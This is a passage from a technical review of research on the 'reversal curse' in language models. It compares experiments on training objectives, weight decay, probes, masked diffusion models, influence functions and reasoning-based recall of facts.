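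Only some of the runs with a weight decay of at least 1.0 recovered nearly all the missing facts. Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is "an artifact of an under-constrained training objective". This agrees with the argument from probability that the next-token loss leaves the reverse answer undetermined. In these runs, the regularization and the seed helped determine it.

Weight decay probably helps by favouring shared patterns, as in Ma and colleagues' theory. A rule that connects "father" with "son" and "daughter" can replace many separate associations.

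The test does not completely isolate reversal, because each training document contained all the sentences about one family, in random order. The sentence about Cody's daughter Jamie could therefore come before "Ebony Scott Wall husband Cody Scott Wall". The model then had to predict Cody (A) from a context that already mentioned Jamie (B), although not in answer to a question about Jamie's father. The runs that failed used the same documents, so this indirect signal was not enough by itself.

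The shared family name also narrows the choice, because each family had only three fathers and three mothers. A model that learned the family but not who belonged to whom could be right a third of the time. The failing model the team chose to study closely scored below 40%, which may be little better than such guessing, but the models in the nearly perfect runs must have learned more than the family.

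In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained next-token models on an invented hierarchy of categories and found that they handled reversals fairly well when similar entities had similar properties. Performance dropped when the team chose wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right answer, which made these similarities less useful as clues.

### The bilinear probe and the transpose test

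To find out what distinguished the successful models, Kim and colleagues looked for simple rules connecting the internal vectors of family members. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted a bilinear probe, which gives every pair of people a score for each relation:

$$f_r(s,o)=s^\top M_r\,o$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector, $o$ is the object's vector and $M_r$ is a matrix for relation $r$. The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if false. The team fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, all from the group whose relations were all in the training data.

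In successful models, the probe picked the right person more than 95% of the time in the best of the middle layers. In failing models, its accuracy stayed low, often near the one-third expected from guessing within the family. Two simpler probes, which represented a relation as a fixed shift or as a linear map from subject to object, did not do well in either kind of model. The successful models therefore organized the facts differently, although the failing models had learned the training facts equally well.

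The transpose of a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, should represent the inverse relation. If Curtis is Emily's husband, then $s^\top M_{\text{husband}}\,o$ is high when $s$ is Emily and $o$ is Curtis. Reversing the order of multiplication gives the same number:

$$s^\top M_{\text{husband}}\,o=o^\top M_{\text{husband}}^\top\,s$$

The transposed matrix therefore scores Emily highly when the subject is Curtis, as a matrix for "wife" should. Kim and colleagues found that the transposes worked well as inverse relations in the successful model and poorly in the failing one.

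But this test adds little to the probe, because the way the team fitted the matrices makes the agreement almost automatic. If $A$ contains the vectors of all the people and $X_r$ is a table with a 1 for every true fact, the fitted matrix satisfies

$$A^\top A\,M_r\,A^\top A+\lambda M_r=A^\top X_r A$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the fit favours small entries. Transposing both sides turns $M_r$ into $M_r^\top$ and $X_r$ into $X_r^\top$. The table of wives is the transpose of the table of husbands, so at the same $\lambda$ the matrix for "wife" has to be the transpose of the one for "husband", whatever the language model has learned. The same holds for brothers and sisters, because every sibling pair in the data is a boy and a girl. The test can therefore succeed only to the extent that the original probe does.

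A test of chained relations is more informative. The product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should represent "father", since a mother's husband is the father in these families. The fitting method does not guarantee this result, which held in the successful model but not in the failing one. However, none of the probes used the families with missing facts, so they do not directly show how the model inferred those facts.

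An editing experiment comes closer to a causal test. The team changed a single fact, such as who Emily's husband is, by training one layer on the new sentence with the next-token loss. They then checked the facts that should change as a result, including the reverse fact of who the new husband's wife is. The successful models generally updated these facts too, while the failing models almost never did. Training on a fact in one direction can therefore also change the reverse answer in some networks, which cannot happen in Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model.

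The model had already been trained on many other facts, in both directions, about the people in this test. The result may not extend to a new person who appears in only one training sentence.

### What multiple-choice questions recover

Multiple-choice questions may reveal some knowledge that open questions miss. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' fictional people. (This is a different team from Lin, Chen and Xu, who studied identity sentences for two-step questions.) They left out the people whose facts appeared in both orders, then asked about the others in open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The open-question score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response.

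| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description from name (trained order) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name from description (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name from description (trained order) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description from name (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

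For name-first facts, a model that almost never produced the right name could pick it from four options about 70% of the time. The prompt still didn't contain the fact, but it now included the correct name. The model could therefore have recalled the description for each name, in the trained order, and chosen the name whose description matched, without any association from description to name.

Lin and colleagues found evidence that the models work this way. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. For reverse questions about name-first people, the recalled fact had a name as its subject 82 to 97% of the time. They also analyzed attention in two Llama-2 models and found that names influenced the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

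The same habit would explain why multiple-choice scores on description-first facts were close to the 25% expected from guessing. These models could usually produce the name when asked directly. But given a list of options, they tended to start from the names, and they had not learned in training to recall a description from a name. One model attributed a symphony to the wrong composer on the list and then chose that composer.

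The failure also counts against a simpler explanation of the name-first result, that models choose the name that appeared most often with the description, because that strategy would work equally well for both training orders. Lin and colleagues call the preference for starting from names a "thinking bias" and could not remove it. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three left accuracy near chance, and practice on multiple-choice questions about other people helped only on questions about those people.

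The multiple-choice results therefore show that a model trained on next-token prediction can use a forward fact to solve a reverse problem if the prompt supplies a candidate for A. This is not reversal in the same sense as in the other experiments. The results fit the objective-based explanation well, since the model seems to rely on the only direction scored during training.

### Comparing the successes with the failures

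Wang and Sun's models without names had one token per entity, a next-token loss and examples of reversal. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer GPT-2 and Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token baseline also had all three, but both failed. The baseline, which used a dataset and training method from Lampinen and colleagues, stayed near 0%.

Each reversed example counted below is a fact that appeared in training in both directions. The counts for Wang and Sun are based on the assumption that each entity had one partner in each of the six relation pairs.

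| | Wang and Sun, no names | Wang and Sun, names | Kim and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on unseen reversals | Mean reciprocal rank 0.81–0.98 | 0% | From failure to nearly 100% | Chance or below | Near 0% |
| Reversed examples | About 7,500–300,000 | About 150,000 | 6,000 between parents and children | 140 | 19,800 |
| Entity form | One token | Two tokens, each shared by ten entities | Full name with a shared family name | One token | One token |
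| Weight decay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0–6; success only from 1.0 | 0.9 | None stated |
| Training length | 3 million steps | Not given separately | Each fact about 20,000 times | 3,000 passes, under 20,000 steps | Not stated |
| Is A a target in other facts? | Usually | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |

Two differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues' model failed. It had only 140 examples to learn the rule from, and each entity belonged to just one pair, so a held-out A was never a target. In Wang and Sun's data, each entity was in six relation pairs. If they drew the directions independently, about 97% of the held-out answers were targets in at least one other fact.

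Weak regularization is a less likely explanation. All three studies that report weight decay use AdamW, which shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the stated settings, the shrinkage per step is 0.9% for Zhu and colleagues, 0.03% at the peak learning rate for the lowest successful setting in Kim and colleagues' study, and 0.0025% for Wang and Sun. Zhu and colleagues' model had the strongest decay per step, perhaps too strong, and much less time to learn.

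The failure of Coda-Forno and colleagues' baseline is harder to explain. It had 19,800 reversed examples, more than Wang and Sun's smallest successful dataset. Each held-out A was also the answer in about 19 other reversed facts, so a general bias against producing A can't explain the failure. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same failure in the original experiment. An eighth of their training examples stated a fact in both orders side by side, and the model could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. A much larger batch size made no notable difference.

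Regularization and training length are the most plausible remaining explanations, but nobody has tested this by varying them on this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues used Adam with a low learning rate and do not report a weight decay or the number of steps. Kim and colleagues' results show that such choices can determine the outcome even when the objective stays the same. Some networks learn to generalize only long after they have memorized their training data, and Wang and Sun's three million steps would have left plenty of time for that.

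The effects of other differences are also untested. Lampinen and colleagues surrounded each fact with random tokens, while Wang and Sun did not. Wang and Sun's relations were one-to-one. Lampinen and colleagues assigned each entity one target per relation but do not state whether two entities could share a target. If two entities could, some reverse questions would have several right answers, and training would have taught the model the ones not being tested.

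The number of tokens per name cannot explain the whole pattern either. Two of the experiments with one-token entities failed, and some of Kim and colleagues' models succeeded with full names. Those models may have succeeded because the names were easier to tell apart once the family name had narrowed the choice to ten people. In Wang and Sun's data, people who shared a token had nothing else in common, so the shared token did not narrow the choice in a similarly useful way. Wang and Sun also used much less weight decay, so either difference might explain the contrast.

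### How much depends on reversed examples

Defenders of the objective-based explanation can reasonably point out that every next-token model that reversed the tested facts had also trained on thousands of other facts in both directions. For those other facts, the loss scored the prediction of A from B, so the models had a training signal for reversal and only had to extend it to new facts. None of these experiments shows a next-token model learning to reverse facts from data in which every fact appears in only one direction.

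In Jeon and colleagues' experiment with letters, masked training produced many correct reversals from one-directional data, while next-token training produced none. The training objective therefore affects what a model can learn from such data.

But accepting this reply means dropping part of the original claim. The reversed examples concern other facts, so the loss still gives no direct signal for the facts in the test. If a model can answer those anyway, the failure must require something besides the missing signal, such as too few examples of reversal, separate representations of an entity's two roles, or too little pressure to use one rule for many facts.

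It is also unclear how many examples a model needs. Wang and Sun's scores generally rose with the size of the dataset, but even their smallest one had thousands of reversed facts. No one has tested the range between that and Zhu and colleagues' few hundred. Ordinary web text should contain far more, since it states a great many marriages, parentages and authorships in both directions. Wang and Sun argue that such corpora contain more than enough data to teach the rules, and that large models must therefore fail for another reason.

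## What large trained models show

The reversal curse is supposed to describe language models trained on ordinary text. Results from these models show how much the order of a question matters in practice, but they provide less evidence about why it matters. Outsiders seldom know what text a model was trained on, and that text often states a fact in both orders. Two models with different objectives usually also differ in data, size and later training.

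### Influence functions before the curse had a name

In August 2023, a month before Berglund and colleagues posted "The Reversal Curse", *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues) reported a similar asymmetry. Grosse's team came across it while studying which training texts most affect the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters.

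An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining a large model to find out would cost too much, so the method works from the finished model. It compares the gradient of the answer's log-probability with the gradient for the extra text $z$:

$$\text{influence}(z)=\nabla\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})^\top\,(G+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z)$$

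$G$ approximates the curvature of the training loss, $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. A positive value means the extra text would make the answer more likely. Without the middle factor, the formula is an inner product of two gradients, like the one Jeon and colleagues used to test whether training on one arrangement of a fact helps with the other.

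For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the man. To test whether this order mattered, researchers wrote sentences about invented subjects, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a sentence barely changed its influence as long as the name came after the office, but putting the name first reduced it considerably. Deleting the words about the presidency from the name-first sentences did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the name, not the fact. Sentences about an invented substance called gleem gave the same result.

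The effect also appeared in translation. When a prompt asked for a Mandarin version of an English text, the English came first in most of the 100 training texts with the greatest influence. Swapping the order of the two languages in one of these texts cut its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text had on its own. Grosse and colleagues say that influence generally falls by a factor of ten or more, a larger reduction than in this example.

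Zhu and colleagues proved their results for simple models, which left open whether a pretrained network with many layers would respond to a new fact differently. These measurements suggest that it would not if the update is small. However, they cover only the layers that process each position separately, not the attention parameters, and they describe the model's behaviour only near its final weights. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model could still learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss. This may be how the models of Kim and colleagues and of Wang and Sun succeeded after long training.

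Grosse and colleagues also suggested a mechanism. A transformer's lower layers begin to represent the preceding words, and its upper layers determine the details of the next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" therefore changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers produce the office. Answering "Who was the first President?" requires the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to produce Washington's name. Since the layers do not share weights, neither change carries over directly. Wang and Sun later made a similar distinction between an entity's representations as a subject and as an answer.

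### The line before in Chinese poems

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA and tested its recall on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave a model one line and asked for the next or previous one, without fine-tuning. Poems suit this test because books and websites nearly always print the lines in order, and the model does not have to work out an inverse relation.

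| Model | Training objective | Next line | Previous line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Next-token | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next-token | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B | Masked | 51.8% | 45.6% | 6.2 points |

LLaDA has by far the smallest gap between recalling the next line and recalling the previous one, but mainly because it is worse at recalling the next line. Its gap is 31.7 points smaller than Qwen's because it scores 24.1 points lower on the next line and only 7.6 points higher on the previous one. Compared with GPT-4o, it scores 30.9 points lower on the next line and 11.3 points higher on the previous one.

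The scores for the previous line are better evidence for the masked objective than the gaps between forward and reverse scores. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so Qwen2.5 had probably trained on the poems more often, and its forward score suggests that it had learned them better. It still produced fewer previous lines correctly than LLaDA. A next-token loss would produce this pattern if it seldom trained Qwen2.5 to predict a line from the one after it.

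But the two models also learned from different texts, and LLaDA's data may have contained more material that quotes lines out of order. Nie and colleagues had trained smaller next-token models on the same data as LLaDA, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the poem results do not include them. The next-token models' scores of 34% and 38% also suggest that their training text did not always present lines in order. School exercises that ask for the previous line, for instance, would train a model to recall it.

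### Masked models tuned in one direction

Jeon and colleagues describe the reversal curse in masked diffusion models as much weaker. *DiffER* puts more weight on its persistence. In its experiment with statements of the form "A's parent is B", LLaDA's accuracy fell by half between the trained question and the best reverse one. The paper proposes three causes:

- **Entity fragmentation:** the model fills in the parts of a name at different steps, and they may not fit together. LLaDA wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, for example.
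- **Data asymmetry:** the training statements always put A before B.
- **Relation sparsity:** the training text does not spell out how relations such as "parent" and "child" are connected.

The tests do not separate these causes well. The team attributed only 27% of the errors to fragmentation. They took the low score on the reverse question "Whose parent is B?" as evidence of data asymmetry, and the score on "Whose child is A?", a forward question in unfamiliar wording, as evidence of relation sparsity. The two scores were almost the same, so they cannot show how much of the drop in score comes from the direction of the question.

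The same team's results on companies and their chief executives suggest a different cause. They built this dataset in the same way, with the company as A and the executive as B. They trained LLaDA in two stages, first on the statements with random masking, then on one form of question with the question always visible and the answer always hidden. They ran the second stage separately for each of four forms of question, and each row below gives the results for one form.

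| Question in the second stage | Asked for A's CEO | Asked who runs A | Asked what B runs | Asked for B's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's CEO is whom? | 83.7% | 77.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| A is whose company? | 80.3% | 81.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| B is CEO of what? | 0.2% | 0.1% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| B's company is what? | 0.2% | 0.2% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Each model could give only the kind of answer it had practised in the second stage, whether that was naming executives or naming companies. The models that had practised naming companies almost never named the right executive. If the order of the original statements had caused the failure, the models in every row should have done well on the first two questions, because those ask for the executive given the company.

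Two of the four parent–child models show the same symmetry in a milder form. The model trained on "A's parent is whom?" scored 46.7% on "Who is B's child?", and the one trained on "B's child is whom?" scored 47.9% on "Who is A's parent?". The models trained on "A is whose child?" and "B is whose parent?" scored only 0.3% and 10.4% on the same questions, so the wording of the training questions mattered too. The failure may have been milder in the first two models because parents and children are both people. A model that has learned to answer with a person can still name the right child, but one that has learned to answer with an executive cannot name a company. *DiffER* instead attributes the collapse on companies to an imbalance in the data.

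The second stage trains in one direction rather than in any order. The question always contains A and the answer is always B, so the loss scores B given A and never A given B, as a next-token loss would. The result resembles the prediction bias that Coda-Forno and colleagues found in models that never had to produce A. LLaDA did have to produce A in the first stage, but the 50 passes of the second stage seem to have made that knowledge hard to reach. The experiment shows that one-directional tuning can suppress reversal in a masked model, but it is weak evidence against the prediction that any-order training makes reversal possible.

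It is not strong evidence for that prediction either, because the team did not put a next-token model through the same two stages. LLaDA may also have learned some of the reverse answers in its original training, since the parents and children include real celebrities such as Johnny Depp and Lily-Rose Depp.

The remedy has three parts, one for each proposed cause. The first hides whole names instead of single tokens. The second adds the reversed statements, with matching questions, for 200 of the 1,513 parent–child pairs. The third trains the model to fill in the last word of sentences such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's child", also for 200 pairs. Ordinary training gave 46.7% on "Who is B's child?". The three parts gave 48.8%, 47.8% and 49.2% separately, and 49.8% together.

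Adding reversed facts helped least, which is surprising if data asymmetry is a main cause. The percentages match a test on all 1,513 pairs, so the test apparently included the 200 pairs the model had seen in reverse. Even so, the full remedy produced only 47 more correct answers than ordinary training. On companies, it raised the reverse scores in the first row of the table to just 2.7% and 2.9%. For Dream, the other masked diffusion model the team tested, reverse accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.7%.

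### Direct and reverse questions about Wikipedia facts

Calderon and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models, using 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They call a question direct if its answer is the entity mentioned second in the source text, and reverse if its answer is the one mentioned first. For example, one article mentions the band Love and Money before its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks which bassist formed the band with three former members of Friends Again, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with them.

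The team first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the part of the article that came before the second entity and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. If it produced the right entity more than half the time, they counted the fact as encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro passed this check for 95 to 98% of the facts. The team then asked about the encoded facts without the article, using two phrasings in each direction and eight responses per question.

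All of the 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. This gap is far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, where models trained on a fact in one order scored close to zero in the other. It is also smaller than the effect of popularity on Gemini-3-Pro, which recalled 84.6% of encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

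Awkward phrasing does not seem to explain the gap. The team found no significant difference between questions that followed the source's wording and more natural ones in any of 104 tests. The check for encoded facts favours direct questions, because it requires a model to produce the second entity from the text before it, but this can explain only part of the gap. Even if GPT-5 had failed the check on 5% of the facts and could answer every reverse question about them but no direct one, a gap of about 3.5 points would remain.

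The answer to a reverse question is often the subject of an article, which may be an obscure name, while the answer to a direct question may be a date or a well-known city. Part of the gap could therefore come from how hard the answers are to produce. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by putting some names first in the training sentences and others second.

The test may also understate the gap. The team sometimes added details to a reverse question so that it had only one answer. For example, a question about which film premiered at a certain festival might also name the director. A model that had learned the director's films could then find the answer without any link from the festival to the film.

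The order in which one article states a fact is also weak evidence of the order in the rest of a model's training data. Other pages may mention Paterson before the band, and next-token training on those pages would train the model to make exactly the prediction needed for the reverse question. GPT-5's 74% therefore doesn't show whether a model must see a fact in both orders or whether a large model learns to reverse facts it has seen in only one. If the explanation is that the model saw the facts in both orders, the gap should be wider for rare facts, which fewer texts repeat.

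Calderon and colleagues also asked every question in multiple-choice form, with four options. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that a model without an association from B to A should struggle in any format, and conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall rather than storage.

Good multiple-choice scores on reverse questions do not show that a model has stored a link from B to A. The options include A, so the model can work forwards from each option, as the fine-tuned models of Lin, Fu and colleagues seemed to do. The scores show only that the model has stored the fact in some usable form.

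### Thinking before answering

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which their developers call thinking. Calderon and colleagues tested each model with and without it. Thinking helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions than on direct ones and nearly closed the gap:

| GPT-5 | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
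| With thinking | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

Google Research's *Thinking to recall* also finds that thinking helps models recall facts that take only one step, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It is not obvious why thinking helps, since a model has either stored that date or not and can't work it out by arithmetic or deduction.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps models recall facts. Thinking might produce more varied answers, so that one is right by luck. It might also let a model infer the answer from other facts, or make a stored fact easier to find. They reject luck as the explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made these models' correct answers more consistent. They favour the explanation that stored facts become easier to find, since thinking recovered 40 to 65% of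 the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

This evidence is also consistent with a model answering reverse questions by searching through forward associations alone. The model could think of several Scottish bands, recall the members of each and stop at the one that includes Bobby Paterson. This search works only if the model can recall Paterson when given the band, and the check for encoded facts measures that ability. Thinking should therefore help mostly with encoded facts, even if the model has stored no association from Paterson to the band.

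*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to reason before answering and tested on Berglund and colleagues' dataset. When it succeeds, the model searches for the answer by retrieving a person's description, comparing it with the one in the question and giving that person's name if the two match. The training improved its accuracy on reversed facts, but it still did worse than a model that had the facts in its prompt.

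GPT-5 may have gained so much from thinking because real facts are connected to many others that narrow the search. A question about a Scottish bassist suggests a country, a decade and a few other bands. The fictional people in Berglund and colleagues' dataset have almost no such connections, so a model may have to try one name after another.
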